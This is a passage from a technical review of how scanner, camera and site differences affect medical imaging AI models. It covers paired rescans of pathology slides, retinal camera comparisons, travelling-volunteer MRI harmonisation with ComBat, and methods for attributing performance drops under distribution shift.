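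Pairing can also show that one machine's images are harder for a model to use. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), every network was worst at outlining tumours in images from a scanner called CS2, although all of them had been trained on images from it. In an unpaired test, harder cases could explain such a result, as with the X-rays from the NIH. Here the same tissue was scanned on each machine, so CS2's images must have been less suitable for the task.

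### Stable AUC, shifting probabilities

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, ran a much broader paired test. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital, each from a different patient, on five scanners from three manufacturers. Two of the scanners were the same model, which gave the study a control. The team kept blurred areas in the scans because discarding them would have removed more tissue from some scanners' images than from others.

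They tested 13 pathology foundation models and one network trained on ordinary photographs. For each, they trained classifiers on a separate public collection of breast cancers to predict two versions of tumour grade and the presence of three proteins that guide treatment (the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and HER2). The classifiers' overall accuracy in Stockholm is an external test result, so differences in patients and laboratories affect it as well as differences in scanners. Only the comparison between the five Stockholm scans of each slide isolates the scanner's effect.

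The features changed a great deal between scanners. The researchers took each slide's features from one scanner and found the slide with the most similar features on another. Between a Grundium scanner and a Philips scanner, the closest match was the same slide 82% of the time with the model CONCHv1.5 but only 26% of the time with Phikon-v2. Between the two identical scanners, the closest match was almost always the same slide.

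AUC stayed largely similar across scanners, although predictions of tumour grade tended to be worse on one Grundium scanner with a lower maximum magnification. Decisions about individual patients were less stable, with Fleiss' kappa ranging from about 0.4 for HER2 with Phikon-v2 to 0.85 for the oestrogen receptor with CONCHv1.5.

The predicted probabilities also shifted between scanners. Thiringer and colleagues plotted each slide's probability on one scanner against its probability on another and drew a smoothed curve. For most pairs of scanners, the curve departed from the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. Part of this may be a statistical artefact, because a curve through two noisy sets of scores flattens towards the average even if neither scanner is biased. The average change in probability per slide would not have this problem. If one scanner gives the same patients higher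 probabilities on average than another, at least one of the two must be miscalibrated, since these patients have only one true rate of disease.

An example shows why this matters when AUC is stable. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a tumour is high-grade, and scanner B divides every patient's odds by 2.7. A patient with a probability of 50% on scanner A then gets 27% on scanner B. The ranking, and so the AUC, stays the same. With typical bell-shaped distributions of scores, the results could be:

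| | Scanner A, threshold 50% | Scanner B, threshold 50% | Scanner B, threshold 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 69% | 84% |
| Specificity | 84% | 93% | 84% |

Among 100 patients with high-grade tumours, the model misses 16 on scanner A and 31 on scanner B. A new threshold fixes the problem completely, but the hospital must first know that the scores have shifted. It can detect the shift by rescanning a sample of old slides on the new machine and comparing the scores, which requires no diagnoses.

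Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) report a similar problem in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, which covers small networks that recognise dividing cells. On scanners absent from training, one network had an F1 score of 0.725 at its original threshold. Adding a single constant to all of its scores, chosen to align them with a larger model's predictions on unlabelled images, raised F1 to 0.762, as high as with a threshold chosen using the correct labels. But each scanner in this dataset had imaged different tumours, so the study can't show that the scanners alone caused the shift.

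Consistent models were not always the most accurate. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which learned from images paired with text, were among the most consistent in the Stockholm study but not among the best at its prediction tasks. The features from the network trained on ordinary photographs changed least between scanners because that network gave all slides similar features, and its AUC was poor. Larger and newer models were not reliably more consistent.

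### Training on paired slides

Paired slides can also be used to train a model to ignore differences between scanners. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, tried this with 323 lung cancer specimens. Like SCORPION, the work came from Lunit, a company that develops cancer-diagnosis software. The team scanned every specimen on six scanners, and again at half the magnification on one of them. The task was to predict mutations in the EGFR gene, which affect the choice of drug. Laboratory tests had established each specimen's mutation status, so all its scans shared one reference answer.

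They measure scanner sensitivity with the *coefficient of variation* (CoV). For each specimen, they divide the standard deviation of the model's scores across scanners by the absolute value of the average score, then average the results over all specimens. A lower CoV means that the choice of scanner has less effect on the scores.

The training method, ScanGen, adds a small network after the foundation model, which stays unchanged. The training objective includes one part that pulls together the features of the same specimen on different scanners and another that pushes apart the features of different specimens on the same scanner. Without the second part, the network could satisfy the first by giving every specimen the same features. Carloni and colleagues trained the network on 54 specimens and used 224 for the final test.

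| Foundation model | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, ScanGen | CoV, ordinary training | CoV, ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.768 | 0.389 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.744 | 0.401 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.443 | 0.206 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.324 | 0.215 |

CoV fell for all five models, by between 8% and 69%. The AUC gains are small for a test of 224 specimens, but they suggest that the improved consistency did not reduce accuracy. Training on three scanner types reduced CoV across all six by 27%, and the benefit levelled off at five types. The least useful combinations most often included two similar scanners from Leica.

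The coefficient of variation (CoV) is an awkward measure for these scores, which are log-odds and can be positive, negative or zero. Scores of 0.1 and 0.3 on two scanners give a CoV of 0.5, while scores of 2.1 and 2.3, which differ by the same amount, give about 0.05. A model could therefore lower its CoV by making more extreme predictions, without becoming more consistent. Kappa, or the average change in probability, would have been easier to interpret.

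ScanGen was trained for one task. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) adjusts the foundation model itself, so that other researchers can reuse it for many tasks. Its method, SPECTRA, trains the model on a public dataset called PLISM, which covers 46 types of human tissue, 13 staining procedures and seven scanners. At each step, the model receives 900 small image tiles from one combination of stain and scanner, and 900 tiles of the same locations from another. It must match each tile in the first set with its partner in the second. All the candidates share a scanner and stain, so recognising the equipment doesn't help the model find the right match.

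The study applied SPECTRA to seven foundation models and measured the effect in several ways:

| Measure | Result across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Robustness index | Rose by 0.048 to 0.366 |
| Finding the same tissue on an unfamiliar scanner, among 256 tiles | From 75–98% correct to at least 99% |
| Finding the same tissue with an unfamiliar stain, among 256 tiles | From 56–83% correct to 88–93% |
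| Correlation between predicted and measured gene activity | Rose by 0.002 to 0.017 |
| AUC on 38 slide classification tasks | Rose by 0.009 to 0.038 |
| Calibration error | Rose for four models |

The robustness index comes from PathoROB, a benchmark introduced in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026). For each image, it considers the neighbours, which are the images with the most similar features. SO is the number of neighbours with the same tissue class from a different hospital, and OS is the number with a different class from the same hospital. The index is SO / (SO + OS), so it is high when the features reflect biology more than the source of the image. The hospitals also differ in staining and patients, so the index isn't a paired measure of scanners. The gain is also somewhat inflated, since the researchers used this index to decide when to stop training.

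The matching tests come closer to isolating the effect of equipment, but only the scanners and stains were new, since the tissue locations had appeared in training. On one classification dataset, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points. The models may have stopped relying on clues about the hospital, or they may have lost useful biological information. SPECTRA's evaluation also didn't compare a classifier's probabilities for the same slide across scanners, where Thiringer and colleagues found the most important failure. Calibration error rose on ordinary datasets, so there is no reason to assume that SPECTRA fixed that failure.

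Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, report similar gains for ten models. On average, the robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and performance on slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6 points out of 100. Calibration error rose for five of the models and fell for the other five, although they describe the improvement as having no trade-off. They did not disclose their training images, so it is unclear whether paired slides produced these gains.

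Another approach leaves the foundation model unchanged and corrects its features afterwards. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) uses paired rescans to train a method that looks at other regions of the same slide to predict how a scanner shifts a region's features. After training, the method needs only one scan of a new slide. On SCORPION, it reduced the average distance between features from different scanners by 16% to 39%. This distance is an indirect measure and can be misleading, as it was for the network trained on ordinary photographs in the Stockholm study.

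### The same patients on several retinal cameras

Many studies photograph the same eyes on two cameras, but this isolates the camera's effect on a model only if the model reads both sets of photographs. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software*, Tomić, Vrabec and colleagues (2026) photographed 296 patients in Zagreb on a standard Zeiss camera and a portable Crystalvue camera. Retina specialists graded the Zeiss photographs and the AI read only the portable ones, so a difference between their results could come from the camera, the reader or both.

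On photographs from the portable camera, the AI detected retinopathy that needs referral with 100% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity, judged against the specialists' grades of the Zeiss photographs. This supports using the AI and the portable camera together for similar patients. It also makes a large camera effect unlikely, because differences between the AI and the specialists would have had to cancel it in the same eyes. But the study didn't measure that effect, which it could have done without another patient visit by also running the AI on the Zeiss photographs. It also excluded people with mature cataracts or other conditions that obscure the retina, for whom the choice of camera may matter most.

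*Performance of a New Tabletop Non-mydriatic Fundus Camera* (Padua, Butola and colleagues, 2025) compared photographs of 243 patients in Bengaluru taken with two cameras, an Oivi and a Topcon. The same ophthalmologists graded the photographs from both. For the presence of any retinopathy, kappa was 0.93 among eyes with usable photographs from both cameras. Because no AI was involved, the study measures the camera's effect on human graders, and a model might respond differently to the same change in colour or sharpness.

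Its data also show the benefit of a paired test. Of 485 eyes, 39 had unusable Topcon photographs and 23 had unusable Oivi ones. Padua and colleagues used a test for separate groups to compare these proportions and reported a p-value of 0.03. Their cross-table shows that 27 eyes were unusable only on the Topcon and 11 only on the Oivi. An exact McNemar test, which is paired, gives a p-value of about 0.014 for those counts, although it treats a patient's two eyes as independent.

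In *Two Handheld Retinograph Devices Evaluated by Ophthalmologists and an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, Romero-Aroca, Fontoba-Poveda and colleagues (2024) photographed both eyes of 2,130 Spanish patients with diabetes using a smartphone-based camera, a handheld camera and a standard tabletop device. They ran the same AI on all three sets. The table gives its results for the 4,260 photographs from each device.

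| Camera | Ungradable | Any retinopathy | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | 32% | 284 | 146 | 102 | 36 |
| Handheld | 8% | 372 | 218 | 118 | 36 |
| Tabletop | 1% | 376 | 220 | 120 | 36 |

The smartphone missed a third of the mild cases but none of the severe ones, perhaps because early lesions are small. The device's effect therefore depends on severity, and a clinic where more patients have mild disease would miss more cases.

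How ungradable photographs are counted changes the result considerably. The study reports a sensitivity of 89% for the smartphone, based on 30 missed cases. Yet the AI found retinopathy in 92 fewer smartphone photographs than tabletop ones. If ungradable photographs count as missed cases, the smartphone found at most 76% as many cases as the tabletop device. In practice, a clinic would probably refer those patients or photograph them again, which would take time and money but not leave them undiagnosed. A paired study should report both figures.

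These numbers are approximate. The accuracy results for the handheld camera add up to only 1,334 photographs instead of 4,260. The specialists' reference diagnoses also came from the tabletop photographs, which favours that device. The study gives totals for each camera but not the number of eyes that showed retinopathy on only one camera, so readers cannot run McNemar's test.

### Differences that remain within a pair

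Two photographs of one eye can differ for reasons other than the camera. In Bengaluru, one operator always used the Oivi first, in normal room light, and the Topcon second, in a darkened room. A camera flash makes the pupil shrink, so good photographs may have been harder to take with the second camera. Tomić and colleagues also used a fixed order, although they widened every patient's pupils with drops and had one nurse take all the photographs. A better design would randomise the order, so that each camera is used first for half the patients.

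Pupil drops raise the same question as bad framing in the São Paulo photographs. In the Spanish study, all patients needed drops for the smartphone and 71% needed them for the tabletop device. If a clinic plans to use drops for everyone, every patient would need to have them with both devices for the comparison to be fair, but if it wants a camera that works without drops, the need for them is part of the camera's effect.

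Imperfect alignment can also introduce differences. Two cameras may show slightly different parts of the retina, so a lesion near the edge may appear in only one photograph. Pathology researchers can align scans of a slide with software, but a small error may still move a few cells across the edge of a tile.

Even perfect pairing measures the device effect only in the people or tissue sampled. Pairing within the original population doesn't measure the effect of a new population, and it can miss an interaction between device and population. For example, a paired study of patients with large tumours would find almost no device effect from the scanner that blurs small tumours. Imaging patients from both populations on both devices would cover all four combinations and allow the interaction to be measured, but this requires a larger sample. MRI researchers also pair images across hospitals by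 sending the same volunteers to scanners at many sites.

Rescanning a slide also doesn't show the effect of differences in how laboratories preserve, cut and stain tissue. Thiringer and colleagues' results don't cover these differences, because all their slides came from one hospital. Software that standardises the colours does not fully correct for them. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites evidence that models' features still depend on the individual slide after such processing.

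Comparing stains on the same tissue is harder than comparing scanners, because a laboratory can't easily return a stained slice to its original state and stain it again. PLISM instead uses neighbouring slices of the same tissue, each with a different stain. The slices have nearly the same structure but not exactly the same cells. Even after SPECTRA's training, models matched tissue less reliably across stains than across scanners, and some of the mismatches may reflect real differences between the slices.

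## Travelling volunteers and the statistical removal of scanner differences

MRI uses no X-rays, so researchers can send the same volunteers to scanners at many hospitals. Scans of these *travelling subjects* extend the paired test set across sites. As with rescanned slides, any consistent difference between sites in these scans comes from measurement. The travellers' scans alone cannot show how the patients at those sites differ, but a study that also has scans of each site's own patients can estimate both the measurement and population differences.

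Groups of travelling volunteers are usually small because every volunteer has to visit every scanner. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026) describes two public examples, one with five healthy adults scanned at eight sites and another with nine healthy adults scanned on two scanners.

### Two models with a shared term

*Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues, 2019) was the first study to estimate both equipment differences and population differences. Resting-state functional MRI records changes in blood oxygen in the brain while a person lies still with no task. The team divided the brain into 268 regions and calculated how closely the signals of each pair of regions rose and fell together. The resulting 35,778 numbers per person, known as *functional connectivity*, are used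 by researchers to train models that recognise psychiatric disorders. Almost a third of these connections differed significantly between sites.

Yamashita and colleagues split each site's deviation from the average into two parts. *Measurement bias* comes from the scanner and its settings, so it is the effect of acquisition shift. *Sampling bias* comes from the people the site recruited, so it is the effect of population shift.

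They had two datasets. The patient dataset covered 805 people at nine Japanese sites: 482 healthy volunteers and 323 patients with depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, autism or schizophrenia. Each person had one scan at one site. The traveller dataset covered nine healthy men aged 24 to 32, who went to those nine sites and three others for a total of 411 scanning sessions. For each connection, the team fitted two linear models together:

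- Patient data: connectivity = c + m(site) + s(site, diagnosis) + d(diagnosis) + error
- Traveller data: connectivity = c + m(site) + p(traveller) + error

Here c is the overall average, m is measurement bias, s is sampling bias, d is the difference between patients with a disorder and healthy people, and p is the effect specific to each traveller. Both m and s average zero across sites (s within each diagnosis), and p averages zero across travellers.

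The other terms can be estimated because m appears in both models. Suppose a connection averages 0.30 in healthy people at one site and 0.40 in healthy people at another. The patient data alone can't show how much of the 0.10 gap comes from the difference in m and how much from the difference in s. If the travellers average 0.32 at the first site and 0.38 at the second, the scanners account for 0.06 of the gap, and the remaining 0.04 is sampling bias.

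The method still requires patients with each disorder from more than one site. All 49 patients with autism came from one site, so the model could not separate the effect of autism from the sampling bias in that site's patients, and the bias remained in the estimate.

Errors in the two estimates are also linked. In the example, if the scanner difference estimated from the travellers were 0.01 too large, the estimated sampling difference would be 0.01 too small. Ordinary regression on the real data produced a spurious negative correlation between the two biases, which also appeared in data with no link between site and connectivity. The team added a penalty that shrinks large estimates and set its strength to minimise such spurious correlations. The estimated sizes of the biases depend partly on this penalty.

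### How large the two parts were

A bias can raise some connections and lower others, so Yamashita and colleagues measured its size by its standard deviation across all the connections.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Individual traveller | 0.066 |
| Measurement bias | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Sampling bias, healthy people | 0.027 |
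| Sampling bias, schizophrenia | 0.022 |
| Sampling bias, depression | 0.021 |

Changing the scanner altered connectivity about as much as having schizophrenia did. The equipment part of the site difference, called measurement bias, was also larger than the population part. If the two are independent, their variances add, and measurement bias accounts for about 70% of the variance between sites in healthy people. That share applies to these sites and this kind of scan. The sites in the bias estimates had agreed on a common protocol, and measurement bias would probably be larger among hospitals that had not. These are differences in a model's inputs, and its accuracy could fall by much more or much less, depending on which connections it uses.

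The average correlation between a site's measurement bias and the pattern of a disorder was weak, at 0.13, but it reached 0.31 between the bias of one Tokyo university's scanner and the pattern of depression. A model could therefore misclassify part of that scanner's pattern as depression.

The largest contribution to measurement bias came from the *phase-encoding direction*, a scan setting that determines whether the image is distorted towards the front or the back of the head. The scanner's manufacturer, the type of receiving coil and the scanner model all contributed less. A standard correction for the distortion reduced measurement bias by only 3%.

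The sampling estimates suggest that a larger sample at one site cannot fully make up for having few sites. If every site draws from the same population, sampling bias is due only to chance, and its variance at a site with N people is ξ²/N, where ξ² is the variance between individuals. If each site draws from its own subpopulation, the variance is ξ²/N + σ², and recruiting more people at one site does not reduce σ². The second model fitted better, which favours collecting data from more sites. The evidence is thin, because the comparison used healthy people from only six sites and the second model's advantage in predicting a new site was barely significant (p = 0.047).

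### Subtracting the measurement bias

Once m is known, a researcher can subtract it from every patient's scan and leave the sampling bias in place. This is a form of *harmonisation*, the adjustment of images or measurements to remove differences caused by site or scanner. To test it, Yamashita and colleagues split both datasets in half, estimated m from one half, subtracted it from the other and measured how much bias remained. They then swapped the halves and repeated the test.

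The traveller method reduced measurement bias by 29%, compared with 3% for ComBat, the most common correction that uses no travellers. The ratio of disorder effects to measurement bias improved by 39% with the traveller method and 3% with ComBat.

The test favoured the traveller method in two ways. ComBat received no traveller scans. The same nine men also appeared in both halves, so the test didn't show that a correction learned from some people works on others. In a more practical test, the team trained models on corrected data and applied them to independent data. ComBat gave the best results for recognising depression and predicting age, but for schizophrenia it did worse than no correction. The traveller method did better than no correction on all three tasks.

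### What nine healthy young men cannot show

The models contain no interaction between scanner and patient, so they assume that a scanner changes a given connection by the same amount in everyone. Data from nine men in their twenties and early thirties cannot show whether this holds for women, children, older people or people with a disorder. The assumption could fail if, for example, patients who find it hard to lie still lose more signal on a scanner that is sensitive to movement.

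An interaction would also distort the other estimates. Suppose one scanner raises the measured strength of a connection by 0.06 in the travellers but by 0.09 in patients with depression. The model subtracts 0.06 and counts the other 0.03 as sampling bias in the site's patients, even though the scanner caused it. Sending a few patients to every scanner would reveal the error, though it is hard to ask ill people to travel repeatedly.

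Travelling volunteers can also change between visits. For example, they may be sleepier in an evening session. Randomising the order of visits makes this problem manageable. A scanner may also receive new software after the volunteers have left, which requires another round of travel.

### ComBat

Most archives have no travellers. Researchers then often use ComBat, which geneticists developed to correct differences between batches of laboratory data. *Disrupted Brain Hierarchical Organization in Alzheimer's Disease Progression* gives the version used in brain imaging. For person j at site i, the model of a feature v, such as the volume of one brain region, is

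y = α + Xβ + γ + δε.

α is the feature's average and X holds the characteristics to be kept, such as age, sex and diagnosis. These are the *covariates*, and β holds their effects. The site adds a shift γ (the location) and multiplies the leftover variation ε by δ (the scale). Both γ and δ have a separate value for each site and feature. The corrected measurement is

y* = (y − α − Xβ − γ) / δ + α + Xβ.

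Suppose the model predicts a hippocampal volume of 3.5 millilitres for a woman of 70, and her site adds 0.2 and multiplies the variation by 1.5. A measured volume of 4.0 is 0.3 above the prediction for that site. Dividing this 0.3 by 1.5 gives 0.2, and adding back the predicted 3.5 gives a corrected volume of 3.7.

A site with few patients gives unreliable estimates of γ and δ, so ComBat pools information across features. If a site with 12 patients seems to raise measurements in most regions by about 0.2 standard deviations but in one region by 0.8, some of the 0.8 is probably chance. ComBat moves that estimate towards 0.2, but would hardly change it if the site had 500 patients. Pooling makes the estimates more stable, but it can't separate scanner differences from patient differences that X doesn't capture.

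### One site with only older patients

Suppose site A scans people aged 20 to 40 and site B scans people aged 60 to 80. The hippocampus stays at 4.0 millilitres until the age of 60, then loses 0.04 millilitres a year, so the true average at site B is 3.6 millilitres. Site B's scanner reads 0.1 millilitres too high. The table shows what ComBat would do, leaving out the pooling and assuming that the two sites have equal numbers of patients and equally wide spreads of ages.

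| Average volume (ml) | Site A | Site B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4.00 | 3.60 | −0.40 |
| Measured | 4.00 | 3.70 | −0.30 |
| ComBat without age | 3.85 | 3.85 | 0 |
| ComBat with age as a straight line | 4.25 | 3.45 | −0.80 |

Without age as a covariate, ComBat treats the whole difference between sites as a site effect, so it removes the effect of 40 years of ageing as well as the scanner's error.

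Including age in the model doesn't solve the problem. Volume is flat with age at site A and falls by 0.04 a year at site B, so a single straight line gets a slope of −0.02. Over the 40 years between the two average ages, that predicts a loss of 0.80. The measured difference is only 0.30, so the model estimates that scanner B reads 0.50 too high and overcorrects, which makes the effect of ageing look twice as large as it is. A curve of the right shape would give the right answer, but neither site has anyone between 40 and 60, so the data can't show what shape the curve should have in that range.

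Using travelling volunteers avoids the problem if the scanner's error is the same at all ages. Scanning a few people at both sites would measure the error of 0.1 directly, and subtracting it would leave the true difference of 0.40.

### When the site effect is not identifiable

*When no answer is better than a wrong answer* (Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues, 2025) explains this failure in causal terms. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. In the example, adding any number k to the true volume of everyone over 60 and subtracting it from scanner B's error leaves every measurement the same. Data from a million more patients of the same ages would still fit every value of k equally well, unless the analyst assumes something about how volume changes with age.

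Identifying a site effect from ordinary patient data requires the sites' patients to overlap in their characteristics. It also requires *ignorability*, which means that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, where they were scanned is unrelated to what their scans would have shown on each scanner. An analyst can check overlap in the recorded characteristics but can't check ignorability from the data. Travelling-subject studies, which Bridgeford and colleagues class as cross-over designs, meet both conditions because the same people are scanned on every scanner, as long as those people don't change between visits in a way linked to the scanner.

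If no volunteers travelled between sites, analysts can match patients across sites before running ComBat, so that only comparable patients determine the site effect. They can then apply the correction to other people similar to the matched patients. If very few patients match, the method cannot estimate the site effect.

They applied this to 27 brain imaging datasets with more than 1,700 people. Standard methods produced confident conclusions about site effects even where the groups were too different for a fair comparison, whereas the matched methods classed the data as insufficient. Where the groups overlapped enough, the matched correction changed the data less than standard ComBat did. This doesn't prove the smaller correction was right, because nobody knows the true site effects in those datasets. The case for matching rests on the causal argument and on simulations, where the true effects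 are known.

Large studies with careful recruitment face the same difficulty. *How causal perspectives can inform problems in computational neuroscience* (Bridgeford, Caffo and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which scanned children at 21 American sites. Among 11,757 children, every characteristic examined except sex differed significantly between sites, including age, parental income and education, race and ethnicity, and cognitive scores. Income and education plausibly affect both where a child is scanned and how the child's brain develops, so a correction that ignores them could remove real differences between children.

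Correction may still be possible despite these differences. With so many children, even a small difference between sites is statistically significant, and sites with different average incomes can still have many families with similar incomes. The ABCD figures show that an analyst has to adjust for more than age and sex. To check whether each site has enough comparable children, the analyst needs the full distributions, not just the averages.

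### Children with ADHD

*Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* (Shou, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) tested both corrections on brain structure. The team sent 14 healthy adults to four scanners in Japan. All four were 3 tesla machines from one manufacturer, yet the measured volumes of 40 of 82 brain regions differed significantly between scanners in the same people. The team estimated each scanner's bias from the adults' scans, then subtracted it from the scans of 116 children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 178 with typical development.

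| | Measurement bias | Sampling bias, typical children | Sampling bias, children with ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.056 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| Traveller method | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| ComBat | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.026 |

ComBat removed 45% of the measurement bias, compared with 14% for the traveller method. It also removed about a third of the sampling bias, even though its covariates included age, sex, handedness and diagnosis. The traveller method produced no statistically significant change in the sampling bias. Researchers choosing between them would have to decide whether removing more of the scanner differences is worth losing some real differences between children.

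The ranking for measurement bias is the opposite of that in the 2019 study, perhaps partly because the teams tested ComBat differently. Shou and colleagues fitted it to the same children in whom they measured the remaining bias, whereas Yamashita and colleagues used separate halves of their data for fitting and measurement. The separation of the two biases is also less reliable in the children, because it depends on a regression penalty and on 43 participants with repeated measurements rather than on people who visited every scanner.

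Shou and colleagues got almost identical results when they applied both methods to the travellers' own scans. Average agreement across scanners rose from 0.60 to 0.68 with either method, where 1 means that repeated measurements of each person agree perfectly. The travellers were the same people at every site, so there was no population difference for ComBat to remove by mistake.

The correction made little difference to the medical conclusion. Children with ADHD had a smaller right middle temporal gyrus, a region at the side of the brain, and the estimated difference was −0.255 standard deviations both before and after the correction. The travellers were adults with an average age of 32. No children visited all four scanners, so the study could not test whether the same correction suits smaller heads.

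The travelling-volunteer method can correct only for scanners that the volunteers have visited. *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* used this method on its model development data and ComBat on its independent test data. A hospital that wants to use such a model on a new scanner likewise cannot correct for that scanner with the travelling-volunteer method unless the volunteers have been scanned on it.

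Travellers can also be used to check a correction that was built without them. *Utility of Harmonisation for Fixel-Based Metrics in Travelling Subjects* tested ComBat this way on measures of the brain's nerve fibres and found that it reduced measurement bias. *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners* (2026) used travellers to validate a method that corrects the images themselves, so that any model can use them.

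### Site signals in foundation models

Site differences in a foundation model's features can affect every model that reuses them. Three studies from 2026 found strong site signals in brain MRI features, and two report enough detail to show how hard these signals are to interpret.

*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) used scans of 546 people from six sites in ABIDE, a public collection of scans of people with and without autism. Simple classifiers predicted the site from the features of three networks with the same design: one pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, one pretrained on CT scans and one with random weights. At the deepest layer, the site predictions scored 0.95, 0.93 and 0.96 respectively, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions of age, sex or autism scored no higher than 0.41 for any network at any layer.

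Pretraining therefore did not create the site signal. Rahbar also shrank each scan to a cube of 12 × 12 × 12 points, each more than a centimetre across, and a classifier that read those points directly still scored 0.95. Shrinking the scans removed fine detail but preserved overall contrast and the position of the head. Rahbar had not removed the skull or aligned the heads, so how staff positioned people could have helped the classifier identify the site.

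Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features left at least 95% of the site score. Rahbar concludes that the people scanned do not explain the signal. Age is an unlikely explanation because the shrunken scans predicted it very poorly. But the adjustment covered only three characteristics, and Rahbar notes that others, such as head movement, could still contribute. ABIDE has no travelling volunteers whose scans could answer the question.

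Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) examined two foundation models for functional MRI, BrainLM and SwiFT, in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*. One of their datasets, ADHD-200, included 760 children and adolescents in nine groups from seven institutions. A linear classifier using BrainLM's features identified the group for 94% of participants but the diagnosis for only 67%, while always answering "no ADHD" would be right for 64%.

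Tao and colleagues then built an extreme case of confounding by taking healthy children from a site in Beijing and children with ADHD from one in Baltimore. A classifier using SwiFT's features told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy. Within individual sites, its accuracy for ADHD was 77% at one and 72% at the other. The perfect score came from recognising the site, the same shortcut that raised the pneumonia model's pooled AUC at Mount Sinai and the NIH.

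Three of the nine groups came from Peking University, which had used identical scanners and settings for all three. The third Peking group still formed a distinct cluster in BrainLM's features. Its participants were all boys and averaged two years older than those in the first group, but adjusting for age and sex barely changed the clusters. The remaining possible explanations are unrecorded differences between the groups of children or an undocumented change in the scanning.

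ComBat removed only part of the signal. The table gives accuracy in percent. The linear classifier separates groups with flat boundaries, while the nonlinear one can use curved boundaries.

| Features and prediction | Linear, before | Linear, after ComBat | Nonlinear, before | Nonlinear, after ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, site | 94 | 29 | 90 | 64 |
| SwiFT, site | 89 | 25 | 85 | 52 |
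| BrainLM, diagnosis | 67 | 66 | 68 | 68 |
| SwiFT, diagnosis | 71 | 61 | 68 | 66 |

Always guessing the largest site would be right for 28% of the collection, so the linear classifier had almost no site signal left to use. The nonlinear classifier still did far better than 28%. ComBat adjusts the average and spread of each feature separately but leaves differences in how features vary together. A test that uses only a linear classifier could wrongly suggest that the site signal is gone.

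Tao and colleagues describe diagnosis prediction as essentially unaffected, but the linear classifier using SwiFT's features lost 10 percentage points of accuracy after ComBat. Two of the nine groups contained no children with ADHD, so the site partly predicted the diagnosis, and removing site information would lower accuracy. ComBat may also have removed some real signs of ADHD. Accuracy would fall in either case, so the cause can't be determined from the drop alone.

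Removing site information can also damage features that a model needs. Rahbar deleted the feature directions that predicted the site and found no harm to classifiers that gave one answer per scan, but the networks became worse at outlining brain structures.

The third study is an abstract by Navarro, Aja-Fernández and colleagues from the 2026 annual meeting of the International Society for Magnetic Resonance in Medicine (ISMRM). It reports that site effects persist in the features of BrainIAC, a foundation model for structural brain scans. Public collections such as the one Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025) describe in *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* allow a more direct test. Researchers can run a foundation model on each volunteer's scans from every site and measure how much the features change when only the scanner differs.

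## Dividing a performance drop among its causes

Often a developer has only an internal test set, an external one and a drop in performance between them. *Attribution* methods divide that drop into shares, one for each possible cause. Measuring how much the images differ isn't enough, because a large difference can be harmless. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), images from two outside sites both differed greatly from the original site's images, but the model's AUC fell substantially at only one of them.

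The simplest division has two parts. Either some kinds of image are more common at the new hospital, which is a change in P(X), or the same image tends to get a different label there, which is a change in P(Y ∣ X). Let e(x) be the model's error rate on images of kind x. The increase in error is then the sum of two terms:

- Change in images: Σ e_old(x) · [P_new(x) − P_old(x)]
- Change in labels: Σ [e_new(x) − e_old(x)] · P_new(x)

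The difficulty is that e_old(x) is unknown for any kind of image that never occurred at the old hospital.

### Comparing the cases that two hospitals share

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this difficulty by comparing labels only on cases that occur in both places. Their method is called DISDE, for "distribution shift decomposition". It defines a *shared distribution* that gives the most weight to kinds of image common at both hospitals:

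S(x) ∝ P_old(x) · P_new(x) / [P_old(x) + P_new(x)].

The method then goes from the old hospital to the new one in three steps:

1. Change the old hospital's mix of images to the shared mix. Accuracy falls here if the new hospital has more of the difficult cases that the old one also had.
2. Keep the shared mix and switch to the new hospital's labels. Accuracy falls here if similar images have different labels.
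3. Change the shared mix to the new hospital's full mix. Accuracy falls here if the model does badly on images that were rare or absent at the old hospital.

Suppose retinal photographs differ only in how hazy they are, and a model's accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.80.

| | Clear | Hazy | Very hazy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at the old hospital | 75% | 25% | 0% | |
| Share at the new hospital | 25% | 25% | 50% | |
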